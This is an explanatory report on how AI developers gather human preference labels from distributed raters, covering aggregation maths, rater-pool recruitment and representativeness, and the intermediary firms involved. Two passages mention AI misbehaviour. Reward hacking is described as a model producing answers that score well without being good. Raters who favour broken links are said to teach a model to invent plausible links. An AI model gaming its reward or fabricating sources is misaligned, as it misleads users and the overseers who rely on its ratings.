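# Collecting human feedback for AI from many distributed raters

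## How many small judgments become a training signal

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgments of what an AI system produces, such as which of two answers is better, how good an answer is on a scale from one to seven, or whether a reply is harmful. Developers collect these judgments in large numbers, mostly from people they never meet, and use them to train and check models. In this report, a rater is anyone who gives such judgments, whether they work for pay, volunteer or simply use the product. Other terms in the literature include annotator, labeller and crowdworker. A label is one recorded judgment by one rater, and a project's rater pool is the group of people who provide its labels.

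A large language model is first trained to predict the next word of text gathered mostly from the web. This makes it fluent and knowledgeable, but not especially useful or safe to talk to. Later training is called post-training, and it often starts with people writing good answers for the model to imitate. But good answers are slow and expensive to write, and for a quality like tact there is no single correct text to copy. People usually find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so the comparison became the standard unit of feedback.

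### One judgment, from screen to model

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to the answers of many language models. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer.

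That is a preference comparison. It records the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, but not the reason for the choice. The participant may have known that Zuma had left office, or may have just thought the longer, more courteous reply looked better. The record is the same either way, and only other comparisons, such as those between long wrong answers and short right ones, could separate the two explanations. Often the strength of the preference is lost too. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a project at the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer, then dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

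The developer next fits a reward model to all the collected judgments. This is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts words, is replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. Fitting adjusts the model until the answers raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers build the model so that it can then score answers no person has read.

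Next, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what raters like. A language model trained hard enough against it will learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which is usually called reward hacking.

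Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "RLHF" has become a colloquial label for several overlapping methods. Some of these, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO still relies on the formula below, so the point about counting also applies to it.

### The formula, and what it counts

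Turning choices into scores requires some assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When the scores are equal, the chance is one half. Solving the formula for the scores gives a gap equal to the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters pick A in 75 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. If they pick A in 90, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is ln 9, about 2.20.

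Only the gap between two scores has meaning, since scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the 75 choices exactly as well as scores of 101.10 and 100. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as a measure of absolute worth, and recommends testing a reward model on comparisons that weren't used to fit it. When Bai and colleagues ran such a test, the score gaps of a model fitted to helpfulness labels closely predicted raters' choices, but the scores became unreliable once further training pushed them much higher.

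To find the gap, the fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Writing $p$ for the predicted chance that A wins, it maximizes

$$75 \ln p + 25 \ln (1 - p),$$

which peaks at $p = 0.75$. The inputs are 75 and 25, and both are counts of labels. No term records who gave them. Liu and colleagues spell out the assumption behind this: all raters share one preference mechanism, so it makes no difference which of them answers.

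Weighting people equally, rather than labels, can change the result a lot even when the labels stay the same. Suppose 26 people compare blunt answers with cautious ones that are otherwise identical. One rater prefers blunt answers and supplies 75 labels. The other 25 prefer cautious answers and supply one label each. The standard fit, which weights every label equally, puts blunt answers ahead by ln 3, about 1.10. If each person gets one vote instead, cautious answers win 25 to 1 and lead by ln 25, about 3.22.

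The change was in the aggregation rule, the procedure that combines many raters' labels into one signal. The standard fit also has such a rule, which counts every label equally, even if nobody on the project chose it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on whom and what the project sampled, the assumed link between scores and choices, and the quantity the fit minimizes, so the score is not a neutral "human preference".

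The reinforcement learning step can then magnify the majority's preference. Liu and colleagues show that, under the usual objective, the best possible model produces each answer with a probability proportional to the starting model's, multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model is blunt half the time and the reward gap is ln 3, then with $\tau = 1$ the trained model is blunt three times as often as cautious, which matches the 75–25 split in the labels. With $\tau = 0.5$ the ratio is 9 to 1. With $\tau = 0.1$ it is about 59,000 to 1, so the model is almost never cautious. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a weak penalty can still let a modest majority of labels settle nearly all of a model's behaviour on some point, so it matters a good deal whose labels make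 up that majority.

### Other forms of feedback, and two uses for it

Comparisons are the most common form of feedback in the research on RLHF, but developers also collect several others.

| Form | What the rater does | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two or more answers | An ordering, with no sign of whether any of the answers was good |
| Rating | Scores a single answer, for example from 1 to 7 | A level of quality, though one rater's 5 may be another's 6 |
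| Written correction | Repairs an answer or writes a better one | A text for the model to imitate |
| Rubric | Writes a list of criteria for grading answers | A standard that other people, or a model, can apply many times |
| Red-team attempt | Tries to provoke a harmful or forbidden output | A concrete failure, or some evidence of resistance |
| Thumbs up or down | Clicks a button while using a product | A quick verdict from whichever users bother to click |

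Most of this differs from older data labelling, such as drawing boxes around objects in photographs or sorting documents by topic. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in the course *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, describe that work as mostly objective and human feedback as mostly subjective. Two careful people should agree on whether a photograph contains a bus, but they may well disagree about which of two replies to a grieving person is kinder without either being wrong. Eckman and colleagues add that where raters' backgrounds correlate with their labels, a different set of raters produces different labels and eventually a different model.

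The same rater's click can be used for training or oversight. If it helps train a reward model, it changes how the next model behaves. If the developer instead counts how often raters prefer the new model to the old one, or how often they get the new model to misbehave, the click is evidence about a model that already exists. Both uses continue in 2026. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety and capability report released with them, Anthropic lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as the work it obtains through data work platforms.

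Collecting training and evaluation judgments from the same pool of raters can hide a model's faults. Bai and colleagues noticed that their raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. Raters with that habit will teach a model to invent plausible links, and if they also evaluate the model, they will rate it highly for doing so.

### What people still do in 2026

The RLHF systems of 2022 derived their reward from comparisons that people made. Developers have since found substitutes for some of this human work.

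In mathematics and programming, a computer can often compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests, so no rater has to judge each attempt. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It also points out that a correctness check does not settle whether to reward style, consistency or length as well, so someone still has to decide that.

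The other substitute is AI feedback, in which a model gives the judgment that a person would have given. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models grade each answer, criterion by criterion, with no human grading at that stage. It keeps the median grade and uses the results to train a smaller grading model. According to Eckman and colleagues, language models match human labels on narrow, structured tasks and have beaten crowd workers in some cases, but they can fail where a judgment is subjective or ambiguous. They also warn that evaluation becomes circular if no human labels remain to compare against.

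The demand for expert writing has grown. Many commercially important tasks, like drafting a business plan, have no answer key, and developers increasingly grade them with rubrics. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of this from Surge AI, a firm that sells such data. The firm's experts wrote 1,000 training prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. During training, a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward rises with the share of criteria met.

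People apply their judgment earlier, when they write and test the criteria. Each author grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the AI judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the author had to define alliteration more narrowly. Training a small model with these rubrics raised the share of criteria it met by 15.5 percentage points on prompts kept out of training.

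Writing rubrics by hand is expensive. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the cost prohibitive and uses AI systems to construct rubrics instead. *Rubricon* (2026) does something similar for training but relies on the experts' criteria for evaluation. The researchers trained a model on 1,204 HealthBench prompts using machine-written rubrics, then graded it against those criteria on 500 other prompts to see whether it had improved.

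The market has moved in the same direction. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered answers from 18 people who build or buy "RL environments", which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, that come with tasks and usually an automatic grader. Companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data now sell these environments too. Several interviewees said a task costs between 200 and 2,000 dollars, and one founder said that domain knowledge and prompting skill matter more than machine-learning skills for creating tasks.

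A person's contribution in 2026 may be a two-second click or a page of criteria that a machine will apply thousands of times. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence what share of the feedback each kind makes up. Anthropic's passage on crowd workers, for instance, includes no numbers.

### Where influence can gather

A choice like the one about the South African president can steer a model only if the person making it is in the rater pool, and recruitment determines who is. Developers often work through a firm or platform that recruits, manages or pays raters and may control who gets which tasks. Pay affects who stays and how long they spend on each pair of answers. A quality filter meant to catch careless labels can also remove a sincere one because it disagrees with the others. Instructions tell raters what "better" is supposed to mean, so whoever writes them or the rubric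 influences the labels before any rater sees a prompt. Finally, the aggregation rule determines how much weight a prolific rater gets. At one stage of Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, and the fit gave every comparison it used the same weight.

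## Recruitment and who ends up in the rater pool

A rater pool contains only the people who heard about the work, were able to sign up, passed any screening test and then stayed. A pool can easily be large, diverse or representative without being the other two, though developers and researchers often use these words as if the three went together.

### Large, diverse and representative pools

A rater pool can be large without being diverse or representative. It is diverse if its members differ in ways that could affect their judgments, such as country, age or religion. It is representative if it has the same proportions of each group as a particular population, so calling a pool representative means little without naming the population. Three hundred nurses picked at random from a national register, for example, represent only that country's nurses.

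Suppose a fifth of a country's adults live in the countryside, where 90% prefer cautious answers from an AI model. The rest live in cities, where 40% do. Half of all adults therefore prefer cautious answers (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5). Three developers each recruit a pool of raters to estimate this share.

| Pool | People | Rural share | Expected share preferring cautious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
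| Online crowd | 100,000 | 5% | 42.5% |
| Balanced panel | 200 | 50% | 65% |
| Random sample | 100 | 20% | 50% |

The online crowd is so large that chance error moves its result by only about 0.3 percentage points, but it still misses the true figure by 7.5 points, and adding another million people from the same source would not help. The balanced panel has the most even mix of the three but the worst estimate, because the share of rural people in it is two and a half times their share of the country. Its advantage is that it includes 100 rural people, while a random sample of the panel's size would include about 40. The random sample is right on average, but with only 100 people, a single draw can easily be off by several points, and occasionally by more than ten.

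If the developer knows where each rater lives, it can correct for having too few rural raters by counting each one four times and each city rater slightly less than once. This works only if rural people who do online rating work resemble rural people who don't, which the developer can't check using data from the pool alone. Matching raters to the population has the same limit, because a sample with the right mix of ages and genders may still have the wrong mix of political views or attitudes toward chatbots. Even a perfectly matched sample will produce unrepresentative labels if a few raters do most of the labeling, as happened in Bai and colleagues' project.

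### How paid raters get in, and who gets left out

Volunteers and product users give feedback without being hired. Developers recruit paid raters mostly through open crowd platforms, survey panels, managed workforces or expert networks, each of which screens people out differently.

On an open crowd platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a developer posts small tasks and sets qualifications, and any worker who meets them can start. Bai and colleagues recruited this way in 2022. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what AI developers have published about their training, Chalkidis (2025) reports that Bai and colleagues mainly hired US-based workers with "master" status, which Amazon gives to workers with a strong record on the site, and selected the most prolific. They did not filter by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. Later they added workers from Upwork, a marketplace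 for freelancers. All the raters were in the US, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree.

Those filters removed everyone outside the US, newcomers without a track record, and occasional raters. Choosing the most prolific workers favours people with many hours to spare, which probably helps explain why a few people supplied so much of the data.

People who join a survey panel fill in a profile and wait for invitations, and the researcher decides which profiles to invite. Panels suit academic work because the researcher can set quotas, for instance by age or country, but those quotas can only be filled from the panel's existing members. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited through the panel company Prolific and found that its members outside the UK and US were concentrated in Europe and North America. Samples matched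 to census data were available only for the UK and US. People who had not joined Prolific, or who could not work in English, could not take part.

With a managed workforce, a vendor recruits and supervises a fixed group of raters for the developer, who often tests candidates too. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that led to ChatGPT. Its researchers tested how well candidates spotted sensitive content and how closely their flags and rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Meta's tests for Llama 2 covered grammar, reading comprehension, writing style and agreement with the company's guidelines on sensitive topics. Chalkidis points out that Meta described these tests for people who wrote example answers, and may not have used them for people who compared answers.

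Tests like these screen out careless readers and weak writers, but also people who understand the task and disagree with the developers about which speech is offensive. A candidate who misreads five items gets the same agreement score as one who sincerely disagrees about five. The developers' view of what counts as offensive therefore shapes the pool before raters label any training data.

Expert networks recruit lawyers, programmers, bankers and other professionals for tasks that ordinary crowd workers can't judge. According to the news site Bianet, applicants to platforms such as Mercor and Micro1 do a video interview with an AI avatar. The software assesses the technical depth of their answers but also counts filler words like "um", measures speaking speed, and treats cadence and enunciation as signs of logical thinking. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants.

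At a 2% acceptance rate, 98% of applicants are rejected, and there seem to be no public figures on who they are. Bianet found complaints on Reddit from people with doctorates and long experience of AI work who could not see why they had failed. A test that scores fluent speech as sound reasoning could plausibly reject people who stammer or who speak English as a second language, some of whom may be excellent judges of a contract or a proof. This is a guess until a platform publishes pass rates by group. The low acceptance rate is also weak evidence of quality, since it would fall if the firm advertised more widely.

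Experts also self-select into the pool. Bianet describes the workforce as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who take on extra work. A busy surgeon who doesn't want a second income is unlikely to join. The pool also keeps changing after the interview. On one project, the client cut the time allowed per task while the workforce tripled. A communications specialist who had been billing 20 hours a week got three hours in total over the final two weeks, then left. A list of the people hired at the start would not accurately show who was labelling at the end.

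### What developers say about their raters

Chalkidis examined the documentation of six model families from five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each family, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters, and graded the answers from 0 (nothing) to 4 (complete). Nearly all the useful detail came from the early documents, from 2022 and 2023.

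The InstructGPT paper has one of the fullest descriptions of its raters. According to Chalkidis's summary, 53% were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the US, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. The researchers published their rating guidelines and acknowledged that the model reflected the preferences of a specific group of people. They did not equate those preferences with human values. Chalkidis found nothing more on hiring in the documents for GPT-4 and later OpenAI models. Meta gave no headcount or demographics for Llama 2, and nothing on raters for later versions. Google said it considered diversity of age, gender presentation and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but did not say whether those included preference comparisons. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen contained no information about who the raters were.

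Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to new capabilities, and the growing use of AI feedback in place of human feedback. There is less to disclose if AI feedback has replaced most raters, but if the reason is secrecy, the rater pools may be as important as ever.

OpenAI's 2026 documents don't show who is in its rater pool. The system card for GPT-5.6 lists information from "human trainers" among the sources of training data. The training data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) omits that phrase, but people still helped create the data. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an EU disclosure form dated a day earlier, says that OpenAI and its vendors create data, and that "experienced professionals" helped produce examples of real office work. It does not name the vendors, or say how many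 professionals took part or where they live.

In its July summary, Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the ingredients of post-training, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Anthropic gives a little more detail in its card for Claude Fable 5.1, saying that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and are committed to safe working practices, and that its contracts set out wellness standards for crowd workers. These policies don't show who the raters are.

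An outside audit found much the same. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, though part of that drop may come from new questions and a different set of companies. The scores on individual questions are more informative. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the company's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, has three questions on newly created human data: where it came from, what instructions the workers got, and where the workers were located and how they were paid and protected. OpenAI scored zero on all three, including the last, where a developer could earn the point just by stating that it didn't know.

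### PRISM: changing the people changes the winner

Since developers publish so little, the best evidence on whether the choice of raters matters comes from academic datasets. Most preference datasets do not record who gave each label. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM, the source of the South African president example, to link every rating to a detailed but pseudonymous profile of the rater.

In late 2023 Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Participants began with a survey about their background and what they wanted from an AI model. They were then asked to have six conversations with models: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Most took part in this second stage, producing 8,011 conversations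 with 21 models.

The participant wrote the opening message, and up to four models replied. They then rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The highest-rated model carried on the conversation. Nobody told participants what a good answer looked like. The models were told to keep replies within 50 words so that length would not decide the result.

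Kirk and colleagues recruited at least 300 people in each of the UK and the US, matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of people. PRISM as a whole is therefore diverse but not representative of any population. Its UK and US portions are roughly representative of their countries, though even these matched samples differ somewhat from recent census data.

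The choice of participants affected which subjects came up. US participants asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Participants also disagreed about which answers were good when they asked the same question, as did the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked some version of "Does God exist?"

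Kirk and colleagues then ranked the models by turning the ratings into head-to-head contests. They imagined a walker moving between models, who is more likely to step to a model the more often it beats the current one. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends there. They used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, chosen so that each person contributed equally across the three conversation types. Google's PaLM 2 came second overall but fell four places when only US participants were counted. The small Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied by subject, with Zephyr 7B doing well on controversial topics and much less well when people could ask about anything.

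Some of these jumps are probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people, the results were so noisy that the top ten models were almost tied, and the regional groups outside the UK and US are also fairly small. The models are long obsolete, so the rankings now matter only as evidence that rankings can change.

In the most direct test, Kirk and colleagues took the model that a small group rated highest on average and measured how well it suited everybody else. They repeated this many times with random groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative samples, and with groups of 100 made up only of men, only of White people, or only of people aged 45 and over.

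Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the US, groups of 100 men picked models that were worse for the population than those picked by groups of 100 drawn from the whole sample. The men's choice was less likely to reach some levels of satisfaction, and no more likely to reach any level.

More surprisingly, groups of 100 White participants produced better average results for the US population than representative groups of the same size, but left non-White people worse off. This is probably because most of the sample is White, so a more uniform group identifies the majority's favourite with less noise. A good average score therefore may not mean that a pool was fair to everyone. Careful recruitment alone isn't enough to ensure fairness, because a rule that picks the option with the highest average score can still overlook the preferences of a minority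 that is fully represented in the pool.

No amount of recruiting would have produced a model that everyone preferred. The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a given participant's first choice when shown beside three others picked at random.

### PLURAL's way around the panel

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) object that PRISM remains heavily Western even though it reaches 75 countries. More than 65% of its participants are White, and over 40% come from the UK or US. They also criticize the later Community Alignment dataset for covering only three non-Western countries. They argue that both datasets mostly capture what people like in a chatbot's answers, and less of the cultural values behind those preferences.

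The first complaint is fair about the dataset as a whole, and Kirk and colleagues make it themselves. It is weaker against their experiments on the US sample, because the large US group made a census-matched comparison possible.

Agarwal and colleagues don't recruit raters for their dataset but build it from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines two long-running surveys of 156,658 people in 92 countries, with nationally representative samples and mostly face-to-face interviews. They select 100 people from each of 20 countries, matched to the country on sex, age and education. They keep 41 groups of questions about what people *ought* to do, such as which qualities parents should encourage in children, and drop questions about personal habits or the state of the world.

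A language model then receives one person's profile and answers to a group of questions. It invents five realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. A second step expands the replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer. This produces about 500,000 comparisons, or more than 200 for each respondent. Respondents never saw the comparisons made from their answers.

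The synthetic comparisons preserve some of the survey's signal. A simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the original answers and 78% using the synthetic comparisons, against 20% by chance. Agarwal and colleagues also trained versions of a small Llama model, each on data from a single country, and compared their responses to workplace and social dilemmas with the countries' scores in a separate study of culture. Training reduced the average error by up to 27.7% relative to strong baselines.

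PLURAL reaches people whom online panels miss, but it relies on language models to predict how they would judge an AI's answer. Those predictions may be wrong, because someone who believes that children should obey their parents may not want a chatbot to say so. PRISM also gives some reason to doubt them. Its participants said in a survey which qualities they cared about in an AI model, but the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers matched those qualities only weakly. Kirk and colleagues caution that the design of the task may explain some of that gap, and they asked about qualities like creativity and factuality rather than about family or religion.

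For their final check, Agarwal and colleagues returned to Prolific and hired 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to say which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. These evaluators favoured the models trained on PLURAL. The test used the prompts on which the two models differed most by an automated score, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is hard to judge. Prolific had too few members in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to run the test there, although an outside check would be most useful in places like these.

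PLURAL's sample also shows why a claim that a sample is "representative" needs to name the population. A hundred Indians and a hundred Zimbabweans can each represent their own country, but pooled with equal weight they don't represent the two countries' combined population, because India has more than 80 times as many people. Equal weight may be reasonable for a dataset meant to cover many cultures, but random sampling within countries doesn't determine how much each country's views should count.

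### Does it matter who judges a fact?

For a question with a correct answer, it is reasonable to want raters who know the answer, even if they don't represent the wider population. Suppose a tax question has two candidate replies, one right and one wrong. If tax lawyers pick the right one 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry score gap in its favour is ln 19, about 2.94. If a random sample of adults picks it only 40% of the time because the wrong reply repeats a popular misconception, the gap is about −0.41. Training on the sample's ratings would then teach the model to repeat the misconception, even if the sample were perfectly representative.

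PRISM's survey is consistent with this. Participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. When asked whether an AI model should reflect their own values, they gave an average score of 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. When nearly everyone wants the same thing and the only difficulty is telling whether an answer provides it, raters' competence matters far more than their demographic balance.

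The objection fails when an expert task also involves a question that expertise can't settle. For example, a patient asks about a new drug and gets two replies, one opening with its benefits and the other with a rare but fatal side effect. A pharmacist can confirm that both are accurate, but which one is better depends on what patients want to know and how they handle bad news, and a pharmacist has no more authority on that than patients do.

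Even on the strictly professional part, it matters which experts are in the pool. Of two competent doctors, one at a well-funded hospital might reward an answer that recommends a scan, while one at a rural clinic without a scanner would mark it down as useless. The pool here should represent the profession rather than the public, and specialists who had spare hours and interviewed well with an avatar may represent it poorly.

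A developer can largely separate judgments of correctness from preferences by having specialists judge which answers are correct and a broader pool judge which of the correct answers is preferable. If raters only pick the "better" answer, the developer can't tell how much of their choice reflects expertise and how much reflects taste.

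## The firms between raters and developers

Developers rarely recruit raters themselves, whether they need lawyers for one question or the general public for another. They usually pay an intermediary, a firm or platform that recruits, manages or pays raters on a developer's behalf. The work consists of finding people, vetting them, assigning tasks, monitoring the work, paying raters, and filtering out labels that look bad.

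Companies' descriptions of themselves seldom make clear which of these they do. Scale AI (2026) calls itself an "AI applications and data infrastructure company" in a press release. Sama, a San Francisco firm with a large office in Nairobi, describes itself as an "ethical AI company", according to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026). Sorting intermediaries by what they do is more useful.

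| Type | What the intermediary does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Runs the accounts, the task list and the payments, while the developer sets entry conditions and accepts or rejects the work | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Managed workforce | Recruits and supervises raters, usually contractors working from home, and delivers finished labels | Scale AI, through its Outlier platform |
| Outsourcing contractor | Hires its own staff, often in an office with human supervisors, to carry out a client's work | Sama |
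| Expert network | Finds and vets people with a profession and places them on projects | Mercor |

Firms often fit more than one row. Mercor finds experts but also supervises their projects and tracks their hours. Scale began with contractors doing simple labelling, and Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, reports that it has gradually added people with doctorates and nursing degrees. Pidoux and colleagues separate outsourcing contractors from crowd platforms by whether people or software manage the workers, but Mercor uses both.

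Where the filtering happens matters a lot to a developer. A developer using a marketplace can see every label it ordered, including the ones it rejects, while one that buys finished data may see only the labels that passed the firm's checks.

### What each link in the chain knows

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, follows a writer it calls Katya. Katya saw a job advertised on LinkedIn by a company named Crossing Hurdles, but the link led to a different company, Mercor. After being interviewed, signing a contract, undergoing a background check and installing monitoring software, Katya joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria. Other workers then reviewed the results. Managers referred to the company that had ordered the work only as "the client".

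Katya never learned whose model she was working on, which is normal in the industry. Projects have code names, and workers who guess the client's identity are not allowed to tell anyone, even colleagues on the same project. Under one Mercor agreement, they can say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Some workers are so afraid of dismissal that they disguise even the code names on public forums, calling a project named Raven "Poe", for example.

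There can be further intermediaries between raters and developers. Some of Scale's raters sign up through its platforms Outlier or Remotasks, which together had supplied more than 240,000 gig workers when TIME (2025) profiled the company. Others reached Scale through HireArt, a staffing firm.

Pidoux and colleagues tried to map the whole chain from raters in Africa to developers. Their team included members of the African Content Moderators Union, who knew which companies had changed names and which describe their business only as "call centre services". A person hired as a "customer service representative" may spend part of the day labelling data. The team identified 17 firms. Ten had active operations in Africa, spread over 43 of the continent's 55 countries, and some of the others hired Africans remotely. The team could find client information for only seven firms, whose clients were mostly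 in the US and Europe.

They also surveyed 81 workers. When asked which company they had worked for, 15 chose Facebook or its parent Meta, and most of those also named an outsourcing firm. Pidoux and colleagues take this as a sign of how contested the employment relationship is. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up. The survey is weaker evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, because nearly all the respondents were content moderators, who screen social media posts, and only 21 had done any data labelling. The union distributed the questionnaire through its own network, mostly in Kenya, so people with grievances were probably more likely to see it and reply.

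The developer, the intermediary and the rater each have different information. The developer knows which model it is training and how it will combine the labels, but may not know who gave them. The intermediary has the raters' names, working hours and test results, and a record of the labels it threw away. The rater sees a prompt, some answers and the instructions.

The people whose words or images the raters judge may know least of all. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) reports that journalists found footage from Meta's camera glasses, including bathroom visits and bank card details, had gone to Sama workers in Nairobi for labelling. In the US, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of letting "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users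 Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Some of the secrecy has a good reason. Raters who know whose model they are judging may let their opinion of the company affect their ratings, and a competitor could learn a lot from a list of the tasks a model fails. But a developer can hide its name without hiding the purpose of the work. A nurse might judge an answer differently depending on whether it will train a model for patients or one for hospital staff. Raters who don't know the purpose also can't turn down work they object to.

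### How a firm shapes the signal without voting

An intermediary firm decides which raters to accept, who receives more tasks and whose labels count, even if its staff never compare two answers themselves. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm, and half always prefer long answers while the other half always prefer short ones. A fair sample of their labels would show no overall preference for either length.

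The firm's writing test passes 300 of the 500 people who like long answers and 200 of the 500 who like short ones. The firm then gives more work to raters who explain their choices at length, so those who like long answers get 12 comparisons each and the others get 9. Finally, a check for agreement with the majority discards 10% of the labels favouring long answers and 20% of those favouring short ones. The developer receives 3,240 labels for long answers and 1,440 for short ones, a split of 69% to 31%.

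Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the firm's three decisions simply add up:

$$\ln\frac{3240}{1440} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + \ln\frac{12}{9} + \ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} \approx 0.405 + 0.288 + 0.118 = 0.811$$

In this example, admission caused half of the bias, and discarding labels caused the least. With other numbers the order could change, and biases in opposite directions would partly cancel. A developer could correct for all three if it knew the ratios, but the firm holds the records, and it probably never asked the rejected applicants what kind of answer they liked.

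This is a different problem from concentration among raters, as in Bai and colleagues' project. In the example above, no rater supplies more than about 0.3% of the labels, so a developer that checked only for overactive raters would find nothing wrong. Concentration among raters can also occur without an intermediary, if a developer recruits its own raters and one of them supplies a large share of the labels. Buying from several firms doesn't necessarily solve either problem, since the firms may use similar tests and hire many of the same people.

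In the 凤凰网 feature, Katya says managers on her second project would announce new tasks half an hour ahead. Everyone dropped what they were doing and, as she puts it, fell on the work "like piranhas" while a progress bar ran down to zero. Under a system like that, whoever is online and fast does the most labeling. Almost every worker interviewed said that as projects went on, the requirements grew and the time allowed shrank, and that managers removed people who couldn't keep up and brought in new recruits.

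Firms do need to filter. They sell verified human judgment, and their employees describe a constant struggle to keep out AI-written text. The companies say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to catch cheating, by which they mean the use of AI. One retail specialist, whose job was to write requests that a model would fail, turned off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to make them fail, and then asked another whether the result sounded machine-written. A developer that accepted every label would be buying a good deal of machine-written work. It could instead ask the firm for the discarded labels, with the reason for each, and check whether putting them back changes which responses the reward model scores higher.

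### Scale AI after Meta's investment

In early 2025 Scale's customers included Google, Meta and OpenAI, which competed with one another. That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), the stake carries no voting rights and values Scale at more than $29 billion. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on Meta's "superintelligence" project but stayed on Scale's board. Wang and the interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said Scale aimed to keep serving other companies.

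Other developers worried more about what Meta might learn than about its votes. The tasks a developer sends out for rating show which skills it is working on and where its model does badly. Metz reports concern that Meta would see its rivals' work through Scale, but reports no instance of this happening.

Google planned to stop working with Scale, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, first signalled that her company would keep working with Scale, saying it didn't want to "ice the ecosystem". Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out that work.

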